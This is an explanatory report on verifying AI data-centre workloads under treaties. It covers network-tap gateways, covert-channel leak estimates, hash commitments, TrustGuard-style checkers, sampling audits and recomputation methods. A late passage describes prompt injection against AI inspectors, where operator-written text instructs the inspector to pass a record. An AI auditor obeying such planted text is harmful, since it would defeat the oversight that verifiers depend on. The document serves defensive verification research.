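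According to Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, last updated in April 2026, companies typically remove this encryption before the traffic reaches the building. Some companies also encrypt traffic inside the data centre. In that case, the gateway hashes the encrypted data and the operator stores the keys, so that the checking facility can decrypt the records once the keys are no longer in use. Freely chosen keys would be another covert channel, so the two sides might have to generate the keys together.

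Each packet has a payload, which is its contents, and headers that help deliver it. Some header fields have only one correct value, but the sender can choose the values of others. A computer that opens a connection picks the port number that replies will be sent to. It typically has 28,232 ports to choose from, so the choice can carry about 15 bits. Under TCP, the protocol that keeps packets in order, it also picks a 32-bit number from which to start counting the bytes it sends. Short packets may also contain padding, which could hold any data.

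The gateway sets all padding to zero and replaces the port and TCP's starting number with random values. The starting number needs to be random because an attacker who can predict it may be able to take over a connection. This differs from the reporting server, where the simplest solution was to make every free value predictable.

The gateway also has to store each change, or the replies would get lost. Suppose a machine in the data centre opens a connection from port 40,001 and starts its sequence numbers at 5,000. The gateway changes these to 52,310 and 91,000, then adds 86,000 to every outgoing sequence number. The other computer confirms what it has received using the new numbers, so the gateway subtracts 86,000 from each confirmation and sends it to port 40,001. The gateway keeps one table for connections that start inside the data centre and another for those that start outside. Each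 TCP connection takes up about 200 bytes.

The gateway also collects packets in a buffer and releases them on a fixed schedule at the link's full speed, which removes any signal carried by the time between them. A delay of 10 milliseconds is tolerable because an AI model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token.

A separate processor hashes the payloads. It leaves out the headers because operators don't usually store them for long, and a single lost header would make the hash impossible to reproduce. One hash can cover many packets. Suppose each packet carries one token, each hash covers 150 packets, and two answers of 120 and 70 tokens leave one after the other. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The operator keeps an index of which answers went into which hash, so it can find the right data if the verifier asks for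 it.

The parties have to agree on how much traffic each hash covers. If each hash covered a month of traffic, the operator would have to reproduce a month of work to account for it. But if each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and identify each token by its hash. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip built for Bitcoin mining could try 5.2 × 10²⁰ possibilities in a month. If about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point in a text, the chip could recover nearly seven tokens in a row. Unpredictable details in the payload, such as exact times, would make guessing much harder, and hashing 100 packets at a time would prevent this kind of recovery even without such details.

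Storage is affordable even under pessimistic assumptions. A data centre with 100,000 chips might produce 200 million tokens per second. If it sent each token separately, in about 200 bytes of standard formatting, the operator would have to store 1,260 petabytes a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. The verifier would need 200 petabytes to store one hash per token, or 2 petabytes to store one hash per hundred tokens.

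### Random numbers that neither side controls

To prevent either side from hiding messages in the new header values, the operator and the verifier generate them together, in what cryptographers call a coin-flip protocol. Each side supplies its own device for generating random numbers. Suppose they need four random bits:

1. The operator's device picks 1011, and the verifier's device picks 0110.
2. Each device adds some random characters to its number, hashes the result and sends the hash to the other.
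3. Once both hashes have arrived, the devices reveal their numbers and the added characters. Each checks that the other's data match its hash.
4. Both combine the two numbers with an operation called XOR, which gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they are the same. The result is 1101.

As in other hash commitments, the added characters prevent guessing. In practice, the devices can commit to long lists of numbers at once.

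Without the hashes, whoever revealed a number last could choose the result. An operator that wanted 0000 would wait for the verifier to reveal 0110 and then reveal 0110 itself. With the hashes, it must choose its number before it knows the verifier's. If at least one side picks at random, every result is equally likely, because whatever number one side picks, the other side's 16 possible numbers lead to 16 different results.

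The side that reveals second learns the result slightly early and could refuse to continue if it doesn't like it. But the other side would notice the refusal, and the two sides could throw away the whole list and start again.

The devices prepare these numbers in advance, so packets don't have to wait for them. The gateway must use the numbers in order, which prevents either side from saving a convenient value for a particular packet. Both sides receive a copy of the gateway's output and can check that the next free field contains 1101.

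### Watching the chips instead of trusting them

The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes, and this processor reads all the traffic. An operator would normally refuse such a device, but this one's only permitted output is a fibre that carries the hashes, and the operator can see everything sent along it.

The operator's copy comes from an optical splitter. The simplest type is two glass fibres, fused together and stretched so that light passes from one to the other. It has no power supply, chip or software, and an inspector can examine it with a microscope. FOA's *Testing Fiber Optic Couplers, Splitters Or Other Passive Devices* gives a typical loss of 4 decibels for a splitter with two outputs, so each output receives about 40% of the light and the remaining 20% is lost.

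The operator already has the original data, so it can compute the same hashes and compare them with the copy. If the verifier's processor sends anything else, the operator's hashes won't match the copy.

A correct hash could still carry a hidden signal in its timing or in the light itself. To remove such signals, the operator's re-timing device converts the hashes from light to electrical signals, then sends the same bits on as new light, on its own schedule. Because this device could alter or drop a hash, a second splitter after it sends a copy back to the verifier's processor, which checks that the hashes came through unchanged.

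Each side records when each hash arrives. If the processor attached a timestamp instead, it could hide information in the last digits.

Some of these connections must carry data in only one direction. An optical isolator lets light of a given wavelength pass one way but not the other. Cankaya's working paper describes a stricter arrangement for the link that carries the verifier's requests to the checking facility. The sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has no laser. The operator also places splitters on both sides of the one-way device to check that nothing comes back.

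| Part | Who relies on it | What it might do wrong | How the other side can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash processor | Verifier | Send the operator's data instead of hashes | The operator recomputes every hash |
| Re-timing device for hashes | Operator | Change or drop hashes | The verifier's processor compares its output with what came out |
| Random number generators | One for each side | Choose numbers to suit their owner | Each side commits to its numbers before seeing the other's |
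| Header-rewriting device | Both | Write values that carry a message | Both sides compare its output with the agreed numbers |
| Splitters and isolators | Both | Send light where it shouldn't go | Both sides inspect them |

The verifier's processor could still leak a stolen encryption key by sending it once in place of a hash, because a common hash is 256 bits long, the same length as a strong key. The operator would notice the mismatch, but the verifier would already have the key. The threat of discovery might deter a covert adversary. For stronger protection, the operator's re-timing device could hold each hash until the operator had recomputed it, but the operator could then also block correct hashes.

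Blocking doesn't remove the leak completely either. A processor can still leak one bit by deliberately sending a wrong result, because the verifier sees the interruption when the operator blocks it. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on a maximum number of faults and investigate if there are more.

The operator also has to rule out ways for data to leak out other than through the fibre. A processor that reads all the traffic might store some of it, so the operator must check the processor for hidden transmitters and never let it leave the building with its memory intact. Each side needs some chips that it trusts, though it doesn't have to trust the other's. Cankaya warns that getting trusted versions of the complex signal processors that turn light into bits takes years and expensive infrastructure.

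### What could still get out

Cankaya and colleagues think trying to block every bit is probably futile. They estimate how much an operator could still send through three remaining channels.

The number of packets in each time window can carry information even if the gateway releases them on schedule. A link of 100 gigabits per second can send about 625,000 packets of 200 bytes in 10 milliseconds, so a sender free to choose any number up to that maximum could convey about 19 bits per window. The order of packets from different connections could carry much more, because the operator controls all the connections. The proposed defence allows each connection a fixed number of packets per window and sends the connections' packets in an order set by the gateway. The operator could then signal only by opening and closing connections. Keeping the numbers fixed would presumably require dummy packets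 whenever a connection had nothing to send.

The answers are a much bigger problem. AI models usually choose each token partly at random, and tiny rounding differences can change the result when someone runs the same computation again. A check that repeats the computation has to tolerate some differences, which leaves the operator about 0.1 bits of free choice per token. If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens per second, that comes to 40 megabits per second in the worst case, where every chip is fully busy and the operator controls all the answers.

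The third estimate is of how much information the operator could send by faking failures. The operator can fake a broken connection or a failed chip, and the point at which this cuts off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens can carry about 13 bits. Meta's experience of training Llama 3 suggests that 200,000 chips would have about 96 hardware failures a day, enough to carry roughly 1,200 bits a day. This failure rate is a rough substitute, because the researchers found no rates for chips that serve models.

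| Channel | Estimated capacity | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak a one-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of packets | 19 bits per 10 milliseconds | 0.14 seconds | 133 years |
| Model outputs, worst case | 40 megabits per second | Less than a millisecond | 2.3 days |
| Faked failures | About 1,200 bits a day | 5 hours | 18 million years |

The main defence for the outputs is to make the computation exactly repeatable, which would require the operator to log conditions such as which requests the chips processed together. Alternatively, the gateway could add just enough noise to the model's choices to hide the rounding differences. The chips might then have to send the gateway about 50 candidates for each token and wait for it to select one. This would add only microseconds to a step that takes about 30 milliseconds, but it would make the gateway part of the AI service and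 much more complicated to check.

The verifier could look for suspicious failure rates in the records that the gateway has already hashed. The gateway could also add false failures that look real from outside, which would make the signal harder to read but interrupt some customers' answers.

The worst-case figure for outputs is much lower than a simple traffic limit would allow. If every pod of 128 chips had its own gateway, its share of the 40 megabits per second would be about 26 kilobits per second. A packet counter with a cap of 1 megabit per second would leave room for about 40 times as much hidden data.

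Cankaya's research note estimates that a well-controlled gateway would leak only roughly 100 bits per second. At that rate, 400,000 times lower than the worst case, a one-terabyte model would take about 2,500 years to leak. Nobody has checked the estimate against real traffic, and Cankaya calls this the most important unknown in deciding whether monitoring the edge of a data centre is enough. Even at the lower rate, a key could leak in under three seconds, so the gateway would protect large models much better than short secrets.

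These estimates leave out two kinds of data. The first is hidden information coming into the data centre, which the gateway doesn't limit because customers can ask whatever they like. It could in principle reword their questions without changing the meaning, but this might make the answers worse. The second is information that nobody can check by recomputing it, such as a chip's temperature. As with the reporting server, the parties need a rule limiting how much of it the operator may send. The gateway hashes these readings, so a later check can show whether the operator kept to the rule.

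### What exists so far

Nobody has reported building the complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues mention only one test, a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, and they don't describe how they ran it. A single 100-gigabit link is about 2,600 times faster than that. They say the design still needs testing in practice, and that specialists in computer and physical security should try to break it.

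They argue that the gateway can work at full speed by pointing to separate parts that others have built. NetWarden rewrote traffic at 100 gigabits per second, and Google has processed 37 gigabits per second in software on a single server. Twelve copies of a published circuit could hash about 410 gigabits per second, more than the 320 that the data centre in the storage example would send. The copies would take up about 13% of a field-programmable gate array (a chip whose circuits the buyer can configure after manufacture) that costs about $4,000.

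Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. In Frankfurt, Deutsche Börse installed 60 FPGA-based devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. This shows that a tap can produce reliable records at high speed, even when traders have reasons to hide what they do. But traders don't usually have to worry that the equipment belongs to a hostile intelligence service, as a data centre's operator might.

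In a research note, Cankaya estimates that the main hardware for a data centre with 200,000 chips would cost $885,000, with capacity for 100 times the expected traffic. That is about 0.01% of the estimated cost of Colossus 1, a data centre built by the AI company xAI. A gateway failure could cost more, because it would disconnect a unit of 256 chips from customers, and such a unit might earn about $100,000 a day. Cankaya expects spare hardware to make this manageable. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, using one server for the AI model, one gateway and one server for checking.

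In a full-sized version, a single device would need a huge table of connections, so they suggest dividing the rewriting among software processors, perhaps one for each pod. Cankaya's working paper instead favours fixed circuits without software, because these give an attacker fewer opportunities. According to that paper, nobody has yet built an active warden in this form. The online version, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, calls building one the most "shovel-ready" engineering problem in the field.

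Amodo is working on several related problems, including whether splitters leave enough light for the much faster links inside a data centre. It is also unclear how the parties would install the taps securely and power them.

### Inspecting a device or watching it

Harack and colleagues had suggested a simpler arrangement in 2025, in which network equipment would keep a full record for the operator and send the verifier a stream of hashes. Both sides would verify the equipment, so the verifier would know exactly how it produced each hash. Harack and colleagues left open whether any existing equipment is both fast enough and acceptable to both states.

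Harack and colleagues propose installing two devices, designed by different teams, if no single device is acceptable. Both would hash the same traffic, but only the operator's device would copy the readable data. A third device, from a party both sides find credible, could help raise an automatic alarm if the hashes differed.

Unlike watching a device, inspecting it can reveal what it would do in circumstances that haven't arisen yet. A processor might produce correct hashes for a year and then send a stolen key on a chosen day. If both sides fully understood a device and could be sure nobody had changed it, they wouldn't need to recompute its output or worry about such a surprise.

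The chips that a laboratory can fully inspect are too slow for a data centre's main links. Even if the hashing circuit were simple, the components that convert light to bits would contain complex processors. An FPGA helps somewhat, because its manufacturer doesn't know in advance which circuit the buyer will load and so can't easily sabotage that circuit. Cankaya suggests in a research note that both sides might be able to inspect such circuits, but describes a globally trusted supply chain for processors as "a monumental logistical challenge".

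Watching a device avoids this because it works even when the other side can't inspect the chips. It depends on every output having a single correct value, which is true of a hash and of a header field filled from an agreed list. It also depends on seeing every output, so the parties still have to inspect the splitters, cables and casing, and look for hidden transmitters. This is much easier than examining billions of transistors, though a facility with thousands of cables would still need a lot of inspection.

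The arrangement with two devices is similar to the gateway, since both compare the results of chips that only one side trusts. But matching hashes show only that the devices received the same contents. They don't reveal signals in the headers or the timing, so the parties would still need an active warden and some control over what the verifier's device sends out.

A third device would help settle disputes. If two devices disagree, either could be faulty or dishonest, and each side can blame the other. If two of three agree, the third is the obvious suspect, unless the two colluded or failed in the same way. Rival states would first have to find a supplier they both consider independent. Cankaya's working paper also recommends several small devices from different supply chains that check one another's hashes, so the two approaches could be combined.

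For a data centre's main links, watching seems more practical because it doesn't depend on developing a fast chip that both rivals can trust. For the slow reporting server, one simple device that both sides have inspected would need fewer parts and less monitoring. Either way, someone has to find out promptly when a check fails. In the gateway, the alarm might have to pass through equipment controlled by a side with a motive to block it, and Cankaya lists making the alarm channel secure enough among the unsolved problems.

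## Checking that outputs come from the declared program

A verifier can use the gateway's hashes to confirm what data left a data centre, but not how the operator produced it. Part of a stolen model, for example, has a hash like any other data. The operator can therefore make a stricter declaration that everything leaving the computer will be the result of running certain declared programs on recorded inputs. A verifier who has the program and the inputs can work out what the output should have been and compare it with the data that left.

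A device at the exit can make this comparison for every result before letting it out. Alternatively, the results can leave immediately, and the verifier can have a random sample recomputed later. Researchers at Princeton designed an exit check for a single ordinary processor. The 2026 designs for AI data centres rely on later recomputation.

### A simple device that checks a complex processor

Software can't be trusted more than the processor that runs it. *Architectural Support for Containment-based Security* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a processor that multiplies one particular pair of 64-bit numbers wrongly but is otherwise perfect. An attacker who knows the pair can break any RSA key used on that processor with a single message.

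TrustGuard puts a small, separately made chip called the Sentry on the only path between the computer and the outside world. The Sentry lets data out only if it results from the correct execution of software that a trusted authority has signed. The design doesn't look for faults in the processor, but it prevents any wrong results they cause from leaving the machine.

This check is only worthwhile if the Sentry can be simpler than the processor. It can be, because checking a computation is often easier than performing it. Suppose a program multiplies 3 by 4, adds 5 and doubles the result. The processor has to take these steps in order, because each needs the previous result. It then reports 12, 17 and 34 to the Sentry, which can check 3 × 4 = 12, 12 + 5 = 17 and 17 × 2 = 34 all at once. If the processor reports 13 for the first step and calculates correctly from there, the later checks pass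 but the first fails. If the starting values and every step are right, the final result must be right too.

Much of the circuitry in a fast processor is there to save time. It predicts which way a program will branch, runs instructions out of order and recovers from wrong predictions. The Sentry can't start a program on its own, and it doesn't need this circuitry because it receives the results after the processor has finished these steps.

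The Sentry also has to check that a number read from memory is the one the program last stored there, and it is too small to keep a copy of the whole memory. When data leave its internal store, the Sentry computes a tag from the data, a counter and a secret key. The untrusted processor then stores the data, the tag and the counter. If the processor changes the data, they no longer match the tag. The counter goes up with every update, so the processor can't bring back an old value with its old tag. The Sentry protects the counters with further tags, arranged in a tree, and keeps only the value at the root. Outgoing data wait in a buffer until all these checks are complete.

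### What the check costs

Zhang and colleagues measured the slowdown from TrustGuard by simulating a 32-bit ARM processor with and without it in gem5, a detailed processor simulator. They ran 15 test programs, including file compression, a Go player and encryption. For the longer programs, they picked five points at random, ran 25 million instructions from each to let the simulated machine settle, and then measured the next 200 million.

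In the main setting, the processor ran at 2 gigahertz and the Sentry at half that speed. The link between them carried 16 gigabytes per second, and the Sentry checked up to eight instructions at once. The other rows differ from this setting only as labeled.

| Setting | Average loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Main setting | 15.2% |
| Sentry checks four instructions at once | 16.8% |
| Sentry checks two instructions at once | 41.6% |
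| Sentry runs at a quarter of the processor's speed | 18.3% |
| Link carries 8 gigabytes per second | 27.9% |
| Link carries 32 gigabytes per second | 14.2% |
| Processor and Sentry both run twice as fast | 27.9% |

The paper's summary reports a performance loss of less than 15%, which is true only for the fastest link. In the main setting, most of the loss came from the tags and counters, which took up space and added 31% to the number of memory accesses, rather than from waiting for the Sentry. Each output left about 56 nanoseconds late, including an assumed 50 nanoseconds of travel between the two chips. The system used 41% more energy than the unmodified processor, whereas a second processor repeating all the work would have added at least 100%.

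To measure the Sentry's complexity, the team built a prototype on a programmable chip. The design took 3,543 lines of code, compared with 7,270 for a simple processor and between 15,450 and 22,827 for three faster ones. Engineers have formally verified some simple processors, so formally verifying the Sentry looks realistic. But the prototype used a different instruction set from the simulated ARM processor, so the figures for speed and size come from two versions of the design.

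### A device with no hostile owner

The user of a TrustGuard computer wants its outputs checked. The threat comes from whoever designed or made the processor, and Zhang and colleagues assume that no attacker can touch the Sentry or the physical gap it bridges. An operator under a treaty, however, owns the building and could run a second cable around the Sentry, or try to extract the Sentry's secret key and use it to forge tags. The two sides would also have to agree on who signs the software, because an operator who could sign programs alone could approve any program.

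TrustGuard also does not cover information hidden in the timing of outputs, in energy use or in deliberate failures. A monitor that releases messages on its own clock would deal with the timing for a machine like the reporting server. A treaty version would still need the same inspections, seals and guards as the warhead devices.

The design is also hard to extend to AI chips. Checking one processor core used an average of 9.2 gigabytes per second of the link's bandwidth. Zhang and colleagues considered giving each core of a larger processor its own Sentry and concluded that the data links could not keep up. The design also requires changes to the processor itself, so it wouldn't work with chips already in use.

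They suggest checking only the parts of a program that matter. Some problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to confirm, such as values that make a long logical formula true. A fast untrusted machine can search for the values, and a short program that the Sentry checks can test them in the formula. There is usually no such shortcut for checking an AI model's answer to a customer. To find out whether a particular model wrote a particular sentence, the verifier has to run the model again or obtain a cryptographic proof that someone ran it.

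### One answer from request to verdict

Cankaya considers TrustGuard the most relevant precedent for comparing results before anything leaves a closed facility, a central part of the working paper on AI data centres. Unlike TrustGuard, the facility checks only a sample, does so after the original answers have reached the customers, and contains each party's own equipment.

Suppose a customer asks a model to translate a letter. The answer leaves through the gateway, and the verifier receives hashes numbered 5,001 to 5,003, which cover it. At this point the verifier doesn't know whether those hashes stand for a translation, a software update or something forbidden. The record then goes through these steps:

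1. The operator writes an entry in a manifest, a list of claims about what the computers did. The public version says only that hashes 5,001 to 5,003 cover an answer to a prompt. The private version adds details such as the tokens and the settings of the computation.
2. Some weeks later, the verifier picks this answer at random and sends the hash numbers into the facility over a one-way link.
3. The operator supplies the stored data, the private entry and everything needed to repeat the computation.
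4. Computers belonging to different parties each hash the data, compare the results with the hashes from the gateway, reassemble the answer and check that the manifest describes it correctly.
5. Each party's system runs the declared model on the customer's letter and compares the result with the recorded answer.
6. Each system then checks whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
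7. The systems compare their verdicts. If they agree, the facility releases a short result to both sides, such as the hash numbers and nothing else if the record passed.

The facility is on the operator's site, so the customer's letter and the model never leave the site, even in encrypted form. Cankaya recommends that the facility contain at least three separate systems, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Like the gateway's devices, these systems should come from different suppliers, and they should share as little code as possible. The facility might fit in three server racks.

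The facility's small size matters because the rules for leaks are much stricter there than elsewhere in the data centre. A few kilobits per second escaping from the AI servers may be tolerable if the aim is to stop large-scale hidden work. But in the facility, the verifier's own programmable computers handle the model's weights and customers' data, so leaking even a few bits could do damage.

The verdict itself could leak information. If the verifier could run any program it liked, it could use one audit's verdict to learn the first bit of a secret key and the next audit's to learn the second. At one bit per verdict, a 256-bit key would take 256 audits. One defence in the working paper is to have the small trusted devices accept only programs that both parties have signed.

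If the operator can't produce the data, or the data don't match the hash, the process stops early and the operator fails the audit. If the data match but the recomputed answer is different, the declared settings were false, the equipment had a fault, or the work was not what the operator claimed. If the parties' systems disagree, the facility releases no verdict and the disagreement leads to an investigation. A dishonest operator could therefore use its own system to block a damaging verdict, but could not turn it into a pass, and the verifier would notice the missing verdict.

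### A small checker and a fast machine

Rerunning a large model takes fast chips, which nobody can fully inspect. A verifier can't be sure of even its own AI chips, because their software is huge and full of possible weaknesses. Cankaya therefore divides each party's system in two. A small, simple device holds the operator's claim and makes the comparison, while a fast machine with ordinary AI chips does the heavy computation.

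The small device sends the fast machine the model, the letter and the settings, but not the answer the operator claims the model gave. A compromised fast machine that knew this answer could send it back without computing anything. Cankaya argues that without the answer, the machine can pass only by doing the computation correctly. As in TrustGuard, the part that has to be trustworthy does much less work than the part it checks.

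This argument has a gap, because the operator supplies the inputs and could hide the false answer in them for a compromised machine to find. Using several systems makes this harder, since the operator would need to have compromised the fast machines of every party whose agreement counts. This risk is also a reason for the verifier to fix the model's weights in advance with a hash commitment, so that the operator can't write a message into them for each audit.

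### How many records to check

Earlier examples used small samples to catch a cheater who falsifies one record in a hundred. The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let *p* be the share of records that are false. A record chosen at random is genuine with probability 1 − *p*. If the verifier chooses *k* records independently, the chance that all of them are genuine is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

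*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

With 3,000 checks and one false record in a thousand, *P* is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 95%. The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so a data centre that answers a million requests a day needs the same number of checks as one that answers ten billion.

Solving the formula for *k* gives the number of checks needed for a chosen level of confidence. For 95% confidence, *k* is approximately 3/*p*. The table shows what the verifier can conclude when every check passes.

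| Records checked | With 95% confidence, the false share is below | Chance of catching a false share of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 99.995% |

These checks take very little computation. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 AI chips answers about 17 billion requests a day. Checking 3,000 of them means rerunning one request in 5.7 million. A facility that reran them one at a time would have 29 seconds for each.

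But even one request in a thousand, in that fleet, is 17 million requests a day. If the operator needs only 1,000 forbidden answers a day, perhaps to plan a cyberattack, 3,000 daily checks have a 0.018% chance of finding one on a given day and about a 6% chance over a year. Sampling is therefore good at ruling out large diversions of computing power but poor at finding rare, valuable misuse. How well it deters violations depends on which of these the agreement is meant to prevent.

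The formula also assumes that a check never misses a false record. If a check detects a false record only half the time, the verifier needs twice as many checks. The verifier must also choose which records to check after the operator has committed to them. Otherwise, the operator could prepare accurate records just for the audit.

The same arithmetic makes zero-knowledge proofs more practical, because the operator has to prove only the sampled answers. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a run of a model with 13 billion parameters over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 28 chips could produce 3,000 proofs a day. With 100 chips, or 0.05% of the fleet, a day without a failure would rule out a share of false answers above 0.028%. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to need ten times as much computation, assuming that the computation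 zkLLM needs keeps growing as slowly as it has for smaller models. With these proofs, the verifier's equipment would never handle the operator's data, and the closed facility would be unnecessary. However, the proofs use whole numbers instead of the rounded decimals that AI chips use, so a proved answer may not match the original exactly.

### When two honest runs disagree

The same model can give different answers to the same question because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips keep more digits but still round, and they do billions of additions for each token in an order that depends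 on how they divide the work.

Usually this makes no visible difference to the output. Occasionally, though, two tokens are almost equally likely, and a tiny numerical difference determines which one the model picks. Because the model bases each token on the ones before it, the rest of the output may then change too.

Tolerating such differences creates the gap that produces the gateway's 40-megabit worst case. Without any tolerance, the parties' systems may disagree about an honest record, which would start a needless investigation.

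One solution is to repeat the original computation exactly. The operator must record the type of chip, the model's exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests each chip processed together. Cankaya points out that only the last of these changes while the service is running, and that recording it takes one whole number per step. Software can then repeat the additions in the original order, even on a different kind of hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a fairly small model with 4 billion parameters. The program was a proof of concept not built for speed, but a facility that checks a few thousand records a day can use slow software. A separate system, Verde, fixes the order of the additions in advance and uses more precise numbers. It produced identical results on several types of Nvidia chip.

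Another method, DiFR, allows for differences between the runs and measures whether they are small enough to have an innocent cause. It can detect, for example, that an operator has served a compressed version of the declared model with less precise weights, and it should also detect any other change that affects the numbers at least as much. DiFR is quick because it feeds the recorded answer back into the model. A model has to generate tokens one at a time but can process existing text in a single pass, so here too checking takes less effort than the original work.

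Feeding the answer to the fast machine appears to conflict with withholding the claimed result from it. The small device would have to compare something else that only a real run produces. In Cankaya's example, the fast machine receives the tokens and has to return some of the intermediate numbers from inside the model, which the device compares with those the operator recorded.

DiFR is well suited to showing that an operator used the declared model, because thousands of tokens together provide strong statistical evidence. It is less suited to stopping leaks, because an operator who passes the check still has some freedom in each answer. Other researchers have calculated an upper limit on how much data an operator could hide using that freedom, and Cankaya reports that it is orders of magnitude lower than earlier estimates. Exact replay would remove the freedom, but it would require more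 records and a stricter match. An honest answer could fail if the record gave the wrong number of requests processed together.

### Who decides what an alarm means

A failed recomputation, like any hash mismatch, may come from an accidental fault. Cankaya warns that the agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every malfunction as a violation. The mistaken American belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction shows how dangerous it can be to act on ambiguous technical evidence.

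Counting alarms makes it harder for a cheater to hide among honest faults. Suppose tests have shown that honest faults spoil one record in 10,000. With 3,000 checks a day, the verifier would expect about nine alarms in a 30-day month. An operator who also falsified one record in 10,000 could blame each alarm on an honest fault, but the monthly total would rise to about 18. Honest faults alone would produce a total that high in about one month in 200. An operator who expected to cheat would therefore have a reason to make the equipment look unreliable during the tests that establish the rate of honest faults.

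Repeating the check can also help, since a stray particle is unlikely to spoil the same calculation twice. If the mismatch remains, the parties can open neighbouring records or examine the machine that produced them. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each revealing more than the last, that reliably establishes whether the cause was error or malice. The working paper leaves the choice of steps to the negotiators. Agreement would be difficult, because any accidental fault could force the operator to reveal more of its business to a rival.

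Judging how a model is used is harder than matching its outputs. The parties can check whether a model is on an approved list by comparing hashes, which leaves no room for reasonable dispute. But if an approved model writes 50 versions of a letter to voters, that could be a covert influence campaign, ordinary politics or a lesson in persuasive writing. Honest inspectors might disagree about which it is, and the governments probably would. If the system raised an alarm in such a case, the accused state would have a credible defence, and its rival would have an opportunity to make accusations.

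Suppose one request in 10,000 is forbidden, and an automated inspector catches 90% of these but also flags one harmless request in 1,000. With 3,000 checks a day, it would raise about three false alarms and 0.27 true ones daily, so about 11 out of 12 alarms would be false. A second inspector could remove most of the false alarms, but only if it didn't make the same mistakes.

The parties could respond by agreeing to check only which models ran, not what they were used for. This would avoid most disputes, but it would miss the use of approved models for forbidden purposes, which Cankaya considers the hardest violation to detect. This may still be the better starting point for rivals. An agreement to pause training, for example, doesn't require anyone to judge the purpose of a letter to voters.

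Cankaya proposes making the judging software replaceable. The gateway's hashes permanently fix the evidence, so the parties can re-examine old records with better software for as long as the operator keeps the data. A cheater therefore has to defeat future inspectors as well as current ones. The working paper requires inspectors only to raise few false alarms and to detect enough violations to deter a covert adversary.

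Hausenloy and Li built an early inspector from Anthropic's Claude that reads measurements such as power use and temperature, then gives a verdict, its confidence and the signals it used. In a demonstration, it classified work as training or serving and estimated the model's size, but neither task involves judging a user's purpose. Anthropic's Clio comes closer, because it analyses the meaning of customers' conversations and gives staff only general summaries. It can find coordinated misuse, but Anthropic chose not to connect it to automatic enforcement.

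A protocol called Agentic Witnessing limits what such an inspector can reveal. An AI auditor reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer reveals at most two bits. The "unsure" option would be useful in a treaty because it lets the auditor report a borderline record without making an accusation. The protocol relies on a secure area inside a commercial processor, which rival states would probably not trust, but the same four answers could come out of the closed facility instead.

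Unlike hash comparisons, AI inspectors are also vulnerable to prompt injection. They read text that a dishonest operator may have written, and that text could contain instructions to pass the record. Agentic Witnessing lists this attack as a threat. It is unclear whether progress in AI will help inspectors more than the systems they inspect.

### Pilots and proposals in late 2026

Amodo is building the most direct test of recomputation. Its pilot combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and separate projects cover hashing packets, analysing power use and wiping memory. The company's 2026 account describes the pilot as work in progress and gives no results, so it does not yet show how often the method rejects honest records or how well it catches a determined cheater.

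The startup Lucid Computing is running a testbed meant to answer the second question. It has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. According to Amodo, that team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its findings even when negative. This is better than a company testing its own product, but a research cluster is much easier to control than a rival's data centre.

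Cankaya's complete design, sometimes called the "Glass Perimeter" because the two sides' computers exchange data only through optical fibre, remained a proposal. Several of its parts had working precedents, including the Sentry prototype and the exact replay of Qwen3, but nobody had shown the closed facility working with equipment from parties that distrust each other. How to install and power the equipment securely is as unsettled as it is for the gateway's taps. The working paper also leaves open how much leakage from faults the operator should accept.

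Training is another gap. A few machines can repeat the work behind a single answer, but a training run spreads each step over thousands of chips, so either the monitored area must be much larger or the taps must read the very fast links between chips. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes growing interest in checking only that computers run permitted models, which could support a coordinated pause on training. Lui thinks this work is worth doing but warns against staking most technical and political effort on it. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is arguably more demanding, but it would let some training continue.

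*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. On this view, a treaty signed in December 2026 to pause training would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The tools would later allow the data centres to restart.

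## Outgoing data locked with both parties' keys

Recomputation can reveal a breach only after the data have left the building. This gap is serious if the forbidden data are a new AI model, because a copied model can run anywhere and nobody can recall it. Harack and colleagues propose hardware at the boundary that encrypts outgoing data under two keys, one from the operator and one from the verifier, so that the file can leave immediately but neither side can read it alone.

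Suppose part of the model is the number 417, and both parties use the three-digit cipher from earlier. Encrypting 417 under the operator's key, 395, gives 702, and encrypting that under the verifier's key, 268, gives 960. Only 960 leaves the building. The operator can subtract both keys to recover 417, but only if the verifier hands over 268. The verifier never learns 395, so the most it can recover is 702.

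For a large file, the hardware would create a new symmetric key for each party's layer of encryption and lock it with that party's public key. The verifier can then release the symmetric key for one model without giving up its private key, which would open every other file.

### From the cluster to the neutral facility

Suppose an agreement requires tests for dangerous abilities before anyone uses a new model. The model would go through these steps:

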